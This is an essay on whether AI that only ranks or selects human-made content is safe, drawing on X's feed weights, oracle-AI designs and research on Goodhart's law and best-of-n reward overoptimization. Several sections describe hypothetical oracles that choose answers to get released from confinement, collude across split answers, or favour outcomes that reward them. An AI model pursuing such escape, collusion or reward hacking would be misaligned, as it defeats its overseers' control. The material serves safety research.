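# Is an AI that only ranks human-made content safe? Evidence from recommender feeds

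## How a feed chooses, and what optimization pressure means

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a large stock and puts them in order. Social networks, video sites and online shops all use one. People write the posts, film the videos and list the goods, and the software decides which of them each visitor sees first. Such a system is selection-only if it ranks, picks or rejects existing items and creates none of its own, like a music service that lines up other people's songs.

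Some AI safety proposals would hold much more capable systems to the same rule. One example is the low-bandwidth oracle, a question-answering AI that may only choose its answer from a short, vetted list. The hope is that an AI can't produce anything dangerous if it can't write anything. Recommender feeds have worked under roughly that restriction for years, with enormous audiences, so their record is evidence about whether an AI that may only rank human-made content can still do harm.

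Whether an AI that only ranks human-made content is safe depends on how it chooses what to show. X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusually full account of how its main feed, "For You", does this. An earlier release of the code appeared to omit the numbers that set priorities among posts. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, pointed out that this left it unclear why certain posts appear so prominently. X released those numbers on 13 August 2026. Its stated aim, quoted in Hutchinson (2026), *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, was to let people judge for themselves whether a platform limits their reach.

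### From millions of posts to thirty-five

When a viewer opens the app, X's servers first assemble a candidate pool, the set of items the system may choose from. One viewer's pool might hold yesterday's posts from the 300 accounts they follow and a couple of thousand posts by strangers. The documentation that X (2026) issued in May describes two main sources. A component named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the viewer follows. The retrieval half of a model named Phoenix searches everybody else's posts. It converts the viewer's history and each post into lists of numbers and fetches the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. This first step removes far more posts than any later one, reducing millions of possible posts to a small sample.

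Filters then remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts containing words the viewer has muted. Most of the pool is human-made, but no longer all of it. X's spam checks now include a label for "llm slop", meaning text from AI language models.

The ranker is the model that then scores and orders the items in the pool. X's ranker is the second half of Phoenix, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) that X's engineers adapted from the Grok-1 language model. For each candidate post, it estimates how likely the viewer is to take each of a list of actions, such as liking, replying to, reposting or reporting the post, or following or muting its author. These are all forms of engagement, which means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Pausing on a post for eight seconds also counts as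 engagement, whether the viewer is delighted or disgusted by it. X's May documentation lists fifteen predicted actions, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walkthrough of the August code whose writer used AI to trace it, gives about sixty.

Phoenix scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so a post's score does not depend on its competition. The system then collapses the predictions into one number:

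score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Antipov (2026) listed the main weights from the August configuration in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab.

| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
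| Ordinary sharing | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking through to the post | 0.4 |
| Clicking an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. Many readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code the next day to correct this. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a very large weight the prediction would hardly change the score.

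This example uses invented probabilities and counts only three of the predictions. It compares two original posts from accounts that the viewer follows but that don't follow back. For a holiday photograph, Phoenix predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of "not interested". The August weights give 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.057. For a provocative remark about tipping in restaurants, the chances are 4%, 5% and 0.4%, which gives 0.02 + 0.25 − 0.173, or about 0.097. The remark ranks above the photograph, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it and four times as likely to mark it "not interested".

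After computing the weighted sum, X adjusts the scores. It lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. X can also lift one post from a little-known author to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, and then reorders the posts to separate those that are too similar. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X cuts the few thousand candidates to 50 at this point and shows 35. The extra posts replace any that a last safety check removes.

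Then the viewer scrolls, and X logs the response. The response goes into the viewer's history, which X uses for its next predictions, and is also used to retrain the model. Antipov reports that, according to comments in the code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and counts only if the person saw the post in the home feed. So one person's negative reaction can change what a stranger with similar habits sees a few days later. The home-feed condition also means that the ranker learns mostly about posts it has already selected.

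The public code may not fully match the live system. Several commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside the company can check, and one expected the general code to be genuine but not the "levers" that staff can pull on a running service. The objection is fair, but it casts more doubt on any particular weight than on the general design.

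### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

A ranker's target is the quantity it is built to raise. For X's feed, that is the weighted sum above; for a simpler video site, it might be predicted minutes of watching. Phoenix learns from behaviour how likely a reply is, but the weight of 5 for a reply is a constant in a configuration file, which X's staff can change whenever they like. X's documentation says the company has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, which is true of the predictions but not of the target.

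Platforms do change such constants. Twitter first published its ranking formula in 2023, and the file of weights had already changed once when the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which adds that platforms tend to adjust these numbers frequently. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user named Mick who read each release with an AI model, reports similar changes in 2026. It gives the penalty for "not interested" as −43.2 in August and, after three intermediate values, −55.72 in early December, and the weight of a like as 0.708. These figures are one person's reading, but they can be tried on the two posts above. With the reply weight kept at 5, the photograph now scores about 0.065 and the remark about 0.055, so their order has reversed although neither the posts nor the viewer changed. A larger change may be coming. In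 October, Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

These companies use link-copying as a sign of something else they care about. Meta describes the goal of Facebook's feed as showing people posts "that you find valuable", but server logs record clicks and replies, not whether someone found a post valuable. A proxy is a measurable target that stands in for what the designers or users care about, as predicted replies do for a conversation worth having.

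Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once it comes under heavy optimization pressure. Suppose that on a network with no ranking, interesting posts draw more replies than dull ones, so replies are a fair guide to interest. But posts also draw replies because they insult someone or contain an obvious mistake, and a ranker that puts the most-answered posts on top will promote many of those along with the interesting ones. Authors also notice which posts rise, and some begin writing to get replies.

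X appears to have run into this problem. In November it added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to its description of the reply label, the ranking will not count predicted replies for such a post, though Mick could not confirm that this exclusion was turned on. Still, a company has little reason to build a detector for reply bait unless the weight it gives replies has made baiting worthwhile.

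How badly a proxy fails depends partly on how strongly the system optimizes for it. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours outcomes that score high on its target over those that would occur without it. A feed that fills 35 places from a pool of 40 posts exerts very little pressure, since almost every post gets in whatever its score. A feed that fills them from several thousand can put an unusually high scorer in every place. Better predictions also raise the pressure, because poor predictions produce a ranking closer to random order. X lowers the pressure after the sum by penalizing repeated authors and reshuffling for variety, both of which deliberately give up some predicted engagement. Two platforms with identical targets can therefore apply quite different amounts of pressure.

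### The chronological feed as a baseline

Amplification means showing a kind of content more often than a stated comparison feed would. If political posts fill 30 of every 100 places in a ranked feed and 20 of every 100 in the comparison feed, the ranked feed amplifies them by 50%, though the figure could differ with another comparison feed.

Many studies use the chronological feed for this purpose, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The rule is simple, it doesn't involve predicting anyone's behaviour, and platforms can switch volunteers over to it. But moving from one feed to the other changes several things at once, so it is too generous to treat the chronological feed, as researchers sometimes do, as the natural state of a network without the algorithm.

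A chronological feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, whereas For You also includes posts from strangers. If the ranked feed is angrier, the cause may be the order of the posts or the addition of strangers' posts, and a simple comparison of the two feeds cannot separate these causes. The safety rules also differ. On X, 26 visibility checks apply to strangers' posts but not to those from followed accounts, so the platform can drop a post from a non-follower's feed and still show it to someone who follows its author.

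Newest-first order is also biased, because it favors accounts that post often. An account that posts thirty times a day takes thirty places in a chronological feed, while X's ranker lowers the score of each additional post from the same account. Compared with a chronological feed, the ranked feed will therefore seem to amplify people who post rarely, partly because the chronological feed favors frequent posters.

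Switching to a chronological feed also does not undo the effects of earlier ranking. People found some of the accounts they follow through recommendations, and X's formula gives a predicted follow 4 points, so earlier rankings have partly built the list of accounts that the chronological feed draws on. The posts in that feed come from authors who have spent years learning what the ranked feed rewards. And if users find the chronological feed duller, they may close the app sooner and see fewer posts of every kind, which complicates any comparison of total exposure.

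The baseline is still useful. A trial that switches randomly chosen people from one feed to the other measures how the switch affects them, which is often what a regulator or a user choosing between settings needs to know. To isolate the ranker's effect, the experimenter must keep the candidate pool fixed and change only the order.

There are four competing answers to whether an AI that only ranks human-made content is safe. The first is that selection is safe, because a system that can only pass along what people wrote or approved can do only what people put within its reach. The second is that selection is itself optimization, and selecting hard enough from a large enough pool can steer events much as writing can. The third is that users cause the harm, because they seek out extreme material and would find it under almost any ranking. The fourth is that the same system can do harm or good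 depending on what its designers set it to increase.

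## The case that an AI which only selects is safe

The argument that selection is safe comes mostly from work on oracles, AIs that only answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling oracles and found that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. An oracle can't act on the world directly, but people act on its answers. For example, an engineer who asks for a better pump and receives forty pages of drawings may build a part whose purpose nobody on the team understands.

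One remedy is to have people write the answers and let the AI only choose among them. In a discussion under *Emergency learning*, a post about what to do if superintelligence were six months away, one participant wanted an AI to give only answers that a human could have given. If the AI wrote the answers itself, checking this would require an additional way to compare them with human work. Having the AI choose from a list of answers supplied by people makes that check unnecessary: "Could a human have given this answer? Well, yes, because a human did."

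People can also check every item on a list before the AI chooses from it. Suppose a ministry asks an AI which of 32 flood-defence plans to build. Engineers wrote all 32, and other engineers have checked each one, so every possible output has already been inspected. The AI can't slip a hidden instruction into a plan because it writes no part of the plan. If it wrote its own plan, nobody could check every possible output beforehand. Even a ten-word answer, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10⁴⁰ possible versions.

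This protection doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is. For a single question with a list L of permitted answers,

harm of the AI's choice ≤ harm of the worst answer in L

Even a malicious superintelligence can do no worse than pick the worst of the 32 plans, so if the ministry could accept that plan, it can accept whatever the AI chooses. Many other safety measures, by contrast, get weaker as the AI gets better at finding ways around them.

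*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes two similar restrictions. Operators could allow an oracle only yes-or-no answers, or reset it after each question so that it can't influence a user gradually over many answers.

### An answer that frees the AI

Stuart Armstrong's *Three Oracle designs* (2016) shared a draft on how to get useful information out of oracles safely, which he developed into a 2017 paper with Xavier O'Rorke. The paper pessimistically assumes that at least one of the answers an oracle could give would lead people to release it from confinement. Once free, it could collect far more reward than it would get from honest answers. Reward is the oracle's target, like the weighted sum in X's feed.

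Suppose an oracle earns 1 point for a correct answer but could give itself a million points if released. An answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it released is then worth 1,000 points on average. An oracle that maximizes reward and can find that answer will give it regardless of the question. This can happen even if the users make no particular mistake and have no idea what the dangerous answer looks like.

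Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed two designs for this situation. The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list that doesn't include the dangerous answer. The counterfactual oracle could still give that answer, but would gain nothing by doing so.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Bandwidth here means the amount of information the oracle can transmit. A choice among 32 vetted answers carries 5 bits, because 2⁵ = 32.

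An earlier version of the design, *Confirmed Selective Oracle*, uses the example of 1,000 stocks. The user asks which will rise most over the coming year, and the oracle names one. A year later, the user enters that stock's rank among the 1,000. The oracle's only objective is to minimize this number, so nobody has to define truth for it.

The design is safe only under several conditions, most obviously that every answer in L is safe. The objective in the stock example is dangerous, since an AI that took control of the keyboard could enter a 1 every time. *Confirmed Selective Oracle* points out that if any listed answer would let the AI escape and take over, the AI will select it. People who vet the list therefore have to judge it by its worst item. If 999 of 1,000 answers are harmless, a random choice is safe 99.9% of the time, but an AI that gains from the remaining answer may choose it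 every time.

The oracle's reward must also depend on only one answer. If its score depended on both this year's stock and next year's, it might name a mediocre stock now because buying it would make next year's question easier. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, calls the safe arrangement "episodic", meaning that the oracle runs for a single episode, receives its reward by the end and answers no other questions during it. Its operators would have to reset it perfectly between questions.

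Testing is a poor way to confirm this condition. A participant in the discussion of *Contest* compared an oracle that pursues only its own reward with one that values its copies' rewards just as much. Someone who only watched their behavior in training could hardly tell them apart. People can inspect the list, but this condition concerns the AI's goals, which are much harder to examine.

Finally, giving an answer should not make it true. As *Underspecification of Oracle AI* explains, an oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and it can use its answers to do so. If a widely trusted oracle names a stock, people will buy it, and the price may rise just because they did. Armstrong and O'Rorke call a question "top answer preserving" if announcing an answer doesn't change which answer comes out on top. The question of which of twelve known asteroids will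 pass closest to Earth easily meets this condition. Some influence may be tolerable. The user's own purchases might stop the oracle from finding the very best stock, but one in the top ten would still be a good investment.

Armstrong later simulated a simplified version of the problem. The oracle had to output a number between −5 and 5, and its loss was the squared difference between that number and a later observation, which the output influenced. Armstrong placed a tiny region around 2.5 where the loss fell to zero, to represent outputs that trick the human or hack the equipment.

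One version of the oracle could choose only among the 11 whole numbers. In 1,000 runs, it settled on −2 about half the time and on −3 the other half, with an average loss of 1 in both cases. Another version could choose among 101 numbers spaced 0.1 apart. After trying them all, it output only 2.5.

Limiting the oracle to a short list of whole numbers ruled out the best honest answer, −2.5, which had a loss of only 0.25. The limit excluded the cheat only because Armstrong had placed it between two whole numbers. If the cheat had been at 2, the oracle would have found it too. A short list therefore still has to be checked, although its length makes that easier.

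### Two safe answers can make a dangerous one

Suppose a user needs a 10-bit answer but trusts only 5-bit lists. The user could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle picks from the same 32 vetted answers, but the combined message can be any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs, which nobody has vetted. If one pair forms a message that would free both oracles, each can supply its half, and both gain.

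Similarly, a pharmacist can confirm that each of 32 drugs is safe on its own without knowing which two would be fatal together.

In Armstrong and O'Rorke's solution, the user runs one oracle, verifies its half of the answer, rewards it and shuts it down before starting the other. This suits a question like a long proof, where a mathematician can check each line before requesting the next, but it doesn't help with a password, because half a password can't be tested on its own.

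A feed combines many more than two choices. If X's system fills 35 places from a pool of 2,000 posts, it can produce about 10¹¹⁵ sequences, which amounts to roughly 380 bits. Moderators could approve every post individually and still have checked almost none of the sequences. For example, 35 burglary reports in a row would give a reader the impression of a crime wave, even though each report on its own is just local news.

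Feeds don't meet the other conditions very well either. X filters its pool for spam and some kinds of harmful material, but nobody has vetted each post on the assumption that an AI will pick the worst. The scoring formula mostly counts immediate reactions, which is fairly close to rewarding one answer at a time, but it also gives points for a predicted follow, which rewards an effect on later sessions. And a post gets replies partly because the feed displayed it. Armstrong and O'Rorke describe news aggregators as very weak manipulative oracles. Harm from a feed would therefore count against the looser and more common belief that an AI is harmless as long as people wrote everything it shows. It wouldn't refute Armstrong and O'Rorke's argument, since they never claimed that selection is safe without the conditions.

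### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle may write whatever it likes. Its safety comes from the way it earns its reward. After the oracle has produced an answer, a random device decides whether to erase it before anyone looks. If the device erases the answer, the system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If the device lets the answer through, people read it and the oracle gets nothing:

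reward = accuracy if nobody reads the answer, and 0 otherwise

A manipulative answer can only work if someone reads it, and the oracle gets zero reward whenever someone does. Its best policy is therefore to predict accurately what will happen if its answer stays hidden.

Users have to interpret such answers with care. Suppose a hospital asks how many flu patients it will have in January, and the oracle answers 900. The hospital runs a vaccination campaign in response and ends up with 600. The forecast was still correct for a January in which nobody had seen it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people generally want this kind of risk forecast, since they hope to prevent the predicted harm.

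In Armstrong's simulation, the device erased the output on one turn in ten and replaced it with zero. The oracle learned only from those turns. Its estimate soon approached 1, the average observation after a zero, and the oracle no longer gained anything from the cheat at 2.5.

Holtman proposed a variant in which answers are erased only inside the AI's planning model, where people always see a blank screen. Real users would then never lose an answer, but the AI would have to predict how people react to a blank screen without ever having observed it. Holtman suggested that it could learn from cases where people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would be as uninformative as a blank screen. Both versions become harder to use if people who see a blank screen routinely consult a second oracle, because the first oracle's forecast then depends on the second one's answers.

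Allowing an oracle to write free text creates another weakness. Suppose a counterfactual oracle is asked to predict next year's research papers. If a hostile AI were to appear during that year and write some of them, an accurate oracle would reproduce its writing today. A contestant called cousin_it pointed out that when the forecast periods of several oracles overlap, text from decades ahead could pass backwards from one to the next. Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) reports a $150 award for finding this flaw. Limiting the oracle to a short vetted list largely avoids it, since a hostile AI can't add its own text to the list.

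### What a short list is good for

The usual objection to the low-bandwidth oracle is that it can't do enough. In the discussion under *Emergency learning*, another participant replied that choosing from predetermined answers "extremely limits the AI's ability", which is a serious drawback if people want help with very complex problems. On this view, the restriction only makes it harder for the AI to do anything, without making it safe. The list won't include an answer nobody has thought of, and people may not need the AI if they already know the right one.

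The objection about usefulness applies even more directly to stricter designs. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* considers an oracle that can release only a single predetermined bit. If the oracle is assumed to be safe, its usefulness becomes "the critical question", and the main obstacle is that people have no mathematical definition of the problems they most want solved.

Armstrong concedes in *Contest* that "safety comes at a price", but describes a case where people have written the options and can't tell which is best. A funder has a million proposed AI safety projects. At ten minutes each, one full-time reader would need about 80 years. The low-bandwidth oracle names a team, A, and the funder picks another team, B, at random. After a year the funder compares their work and rewards the oracle if A did better. The oracle's answer is only 20 bits long but could save decades of reading,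 and people write all the proposals and do all the research.

The reply is convincing for problems where good options exist and finding them is the hard part. It doesn't help with problems that nobody has begun to solve. The requirement that people check every item is also hard to meet for a list of a million projects, since people who don't have time to read all the proposals to find the best one don't have time to check them all for hidden dangers either.

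In the summer of 2019, Armstrong's contest offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask either kind of oracle. Many entries confine an AI to ranking or choosing among things people made. William_S, who shared the low-bandwidth prize with Wei Dai, proposed using the oracle to criticize plans for building a safe AI. People first list possible problems with a plan. The oracle then picks one line of thought, and the users pick another at random. They spend a fixed period on both and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful.

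Another entrant proposed an oracle that would rank a million possible experiments. A separate program would choose three at random for people to carry out, and independent experts would rank the results without knowing the oracle's order. The oracle would score only if its order agreed with theirs. Because the experimenters wouldn't know its ranking in advance, they couldn't favour the experiment it had placed highest.

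Wei Dai's "Overlooked Comment" comes closest to a recommender feed. It is a recommender system that relies on a panel of judges instead of clicks. The oracle chooses the most underrated comment on a web forum, and the judges score it alongside a few random comments without knowing which one the oracle chose. The reward is the judges' average score for the chosen comment minus its actual score on the forum.

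These ideas belong to a group of proposals with no single founding text. The proposals range from finding software bugs to ranking screenplays. A related idea, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one.

Some proposals in this family use nominally short lists that are so long that people can vet only the kind of answer, not each answer. In Wei Dai's prize-winning proposal, people ask the AI where to find evidence of the most serious crime now under way or being planned. Each permitted answer combines coordinates on Earth with a place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. At a resolution of ten metres, the land surface alone has about 1.5 trillion locations. In another of Wei Dai's entries, people ask which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster, and the answer can be any combination of them. A city with 100 neighbourhoods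 has about 10³⁰ combinations. Planners might approve evacuating each neighbourhood on its own, yet find that evacuating forty at once blocks every road, which is the L × L problem again.

Wei Dai also proposed a general version, "Consequentialist", which he describes as more or less including the others. People write a list of possible actions, the oracle picks the one with the best consequences, and people carry it out. After some time, judges score the results, and the score becomes the oracle's reward. The oracle is a selection-only overseer because it writes nothing but decides which human proposals go ahead.

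A reply in the same discussion identified a problem that vetting would probably miss. Suppose a hostile AI is about to emerge, and one of the listed actions would stop it. If the hostile AI took control, it could give the oracle the maximum reward, so the oracle would do best by recommending a different action, which might be harmless in itself, such as funding a library. The ministry with the flood plans has the same problem. Its inspectors can confirm that none of the 32 plans will collapse, but if only one would hold back next winter's flood, an AI can do great damage by choosing any of the other 31.

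## The case that selecting is itself optimizing

The ministry's AI decides which of the 32 flood plans gets built, though it writes none of them. On the view that selecting is itself optimizing, a selector and an author both steer events and differ only in how much. Information theory can be used to measure the difference.

### How much a choice can do

Picking one of n items supplies at most log₂ n bits of information, so picking one of 32 plans supplies at most 5 bits. Picking one post out of 1,500 supplies at most 10.6 bits, less than the 13.3 bits a writer uses to pick one word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

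But filling a feed involves many choices. If a selector fills 100 places in order from the same 1,500 posts, it has 1,500 options for the top place, 1,499 for the next and so on, or about 1,050 bits altogether. Someone writing freely with the 10,000-word vocabulary would need 79 words to use that many bits. So a selector filling a long feed has about as many options as an author writing a short paragraph.

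X's ranker scores each post separately, so it does only a small part of the optimizing that selecting posts allows, but a more capable system could plan the whole sequence.

These figures are upper limits. To see how far selection actually shifts what people are shown, researchers usually study best-of-n selection, which takes the highest-scoring of n candidates. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each item, averaged over the items that selection picks. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

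The calculation is short. Place every possible post on a scale from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, so that a random post is equally likely to fall anywhere. For the best of n posts to fall at position u, one of the n must land there and the other n − 1 must land below it, which makes that position n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. The logarithm of this is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n for the winning post. The result is

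KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

That gives 1.40 nats for the best of 10, 3.62 for the best of 100 and 5.91 for the best of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the pool adds a little over two nats, so pressure rises slowly with the number of candidates.

Many papers treated this formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite. Their counterexample is a fair coin tossed repeatedly, with heads chosen if it appears. Ten tosses almost always include heads, so further tosses can hardly change the result. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with the number of tosses. The formula is accurate when the same item rarely appears twice among the candidates, as with posts in a large network.

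### A worked example with interest and outrage

Suppose people engage with a post because it interests them or because it outrages them, but only the interest does them any good:

engagement = interest + outrage

value to the user = interest − outrage

Interest and outrage are independent across posts, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD, the typical spread) of 1. The ranker's only input is engagement, and it shows the post with the most.

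The variances of independent quantities add, so engagement has a variance of 2 and an SD of √2, or 1.41. The winning post's average engagement is 1.41 times the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. That value is half the average gap between the highest and lowest draws, which *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates, and it comes to 1.54 SD for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 draws, a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives 3.24. Interest and outrage vary equally, so each supplies half of the winning post's engagement on average.

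| Candidates | Engagement of top post | Interest | Outrage | Value to the user | Value if outrage has an SD of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 | −2.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 | −3.36 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 | −4.35 |

With 1,000 candidates, the user sees a post more outrageous than about 99% of what people wrote, and gets no more value from it than from a post picked at random. The pool hasn't changed, and its average outrage is still zero.

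In the last column, outrage has twice the standard deviation of interest. It accounts for 4 of the total variance of 5, so it supplies four fifths of any engagement score and interest supplies one fifth. The top post of ten has an engagement of 3.44, with 2.75 from outrage and 0.69 from interest, so its value to the user is 0.69 − 2.75 = −2.06. A larger pool now makes the user worse off.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If outrage has an SD of only 0.5, the value of the top post rises with the size of the pool, to 1.03, 1.68 and 2.17. If outrage neither helps nor hurts the user, so that value equals interest, the user gains 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29 even in the original case. So selecting hard on a flawed measure becomes harmful when whatever inflates the score also hurts the user and varies more from post to post than what helps.

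### The optimizer's curse

Even a selector that chooses well tends to overrate its choice, because the top option usually ranks first partly through a favourable error in its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimates of them have random errors with an SD of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. Whoever acts on it should expect to be disappointed by that amount, although each estimate on its own was unbiased.

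The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler corrected a simulation error a year later, and the expected disappointment with true values one standard deviation apart rose from 0.22 to 0.54. The analyst still picks the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess, so choosing by score is still useful even though the curse makes the winner's score less trustworthy.

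Their remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for such options. This gives unbiased expectations, but if all the estimates are equally noisy, it pulls them all in by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. A platform that corrected its engagement forecasts this way would be less surprised by the results but would still show the same posts.

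### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail under optimization pressure, and random error is only one of them.

Regressional Goodhart generalizes the optimizer's curse. Whoever selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate probably won't be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

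In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores come from conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds. Wind speed, for instance, depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. On a social network, a post with 20 replies may well be more interesting than one with 10, but a post with 50,000 may have that many because people are arguing.

Causal Goodhart happens when acting on a measure changes what it measures. Someone who places windmills according to a wind map will slow the wind if they build enough of them. Similarly, when a feed displays a post, the display itself brings replies. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims, such as authors who write posts to suit the ranker. The best-known example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

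Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, so preventing an AI from writing content does not protect against either. Causal and adversarial Goodhart require someone to act on the AI's selection or respond to it, and a feed would have no purpose if nobody did.

### When errors can be enormous

How much a user gains from hard selection also depends on how often the measure is very wrong. Human height has a light tail, meaning extreme values are so rare that nobody is ten times as tall as average, whereas wealth has a heavy tail, with some people many thousands of times richer than average.

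*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines a score that is the sum of true value and an independent error. A selector discards every item that scores below a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If the error is light-tailed and value has no upper limit, the average value of the remaining items grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, their average value falls back to that of an item picked at random, because selection has only found the largest errors.

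For example, suppose an item's score is its true value plus an error, and true value follows a standard normal distribution. If the error does too, items that score above 10 have an average true value of about 5. If instead the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x², items that score above 10 have an average true value of only 0.2, and those that score above 100 an average of 0.02. An error above 10 occurs once in a hundred items, while a true value above 10 occurs about once in 10²³, so nearly every item that scores above 10 does so because of its error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes the same pattern as a negative correlation, in which higher scores among the top-scoring items go with lower true values.

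Kwa and colleagues also tested whether reward models, programs that score an AI's answers by how much people would probably like them, have heavy tails. One such model's scores for 16,000 chatbot texts looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. That is encouraging, but the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't. The example with interest and outrage has only light tails, yet the user still gains nothing, because engagement equals value plus twice the outrage and the error is therefore largest on the posts that serve the user worst.

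X's score adds up probabilities with fixed weights, so it can't grow without limit. This rules out the extreme mathematical case, but the highest scores could still consist mostly of error.

### Evidence from choosing among chatbot answers

The closest experimental evidence on selection pressure comes from language models. Developers often have a model write n answers to a question and let a reward model choose the best. The reward model only selects, although the answers it selects from are machine-made.

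The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers treated one large reward model's scores as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, had each small model choose the best of n answers, and scored the chosen answers with the large model.

As n grew, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. The true score fitted a simple curve:

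true score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The α term is the gain from selecting, and the β term is the loss, which grows faster and overtakes the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. The experimenters chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher true scores and less overoptimization.

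If a proxy's only flaw were independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would always rise with the proxy score. Each increase in the proxy score would be divided between true score and noise in proportion to their variances, as engagement was divided between interest and outrage. The true score fell, so Gao and colleagues concluded that there was another cause, either a different kind of noise or one of the other Goodhart failures.

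They also compared selection with reinforcement learning, which trains the writing model itself to earn higher scores. At a given proxy score, the two methods gave broadly similar true scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. So in this experiment, limiting the optimizer to selection did not protect against overoptimization.

Selection does have a practical limit that training lacks. Even the best of 60,000 answers is only about 10 nats from an ordinary answer, and reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion answers. A chatbot needs computing time to generate each candidate, whereas a social network's users supply its candidates. The best of ten million posts would be about 15 nats from a random one. A real feed selects less strongly than that, since its first step searches those millions only roughly.

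Later work has explained the rise and fall and looked for ways to stop before the fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, the true score changes direction at most once as n grows, so it may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the example with outrage, it only rises when outrage has an SD of 0.5 and only falls when the SD is 2.

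When the true score rises and then falls as n grows, the best n is at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding this n, but it needs a sample of items with known true scores. They also recommend a softer rule that usually picks a high-scoring item, but not always the highest. Both remedies work by giving up some of the proxy score.

The problem has persisted in newer work. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as a reward model chose among more answers. When a penalty for uncertain estimates made the selection more cautious, accuracy kept improving. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judged methods by how often the chosen answer beats a rival answer, which is closer to how developers evaluate them. Plain best-of-n was still open to exploitation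 by this standard, but a modified version provably wasn't. Changing how a selector chooses can therefore make it much safer, but merely forbidding it to write doesn't change how it chooses.

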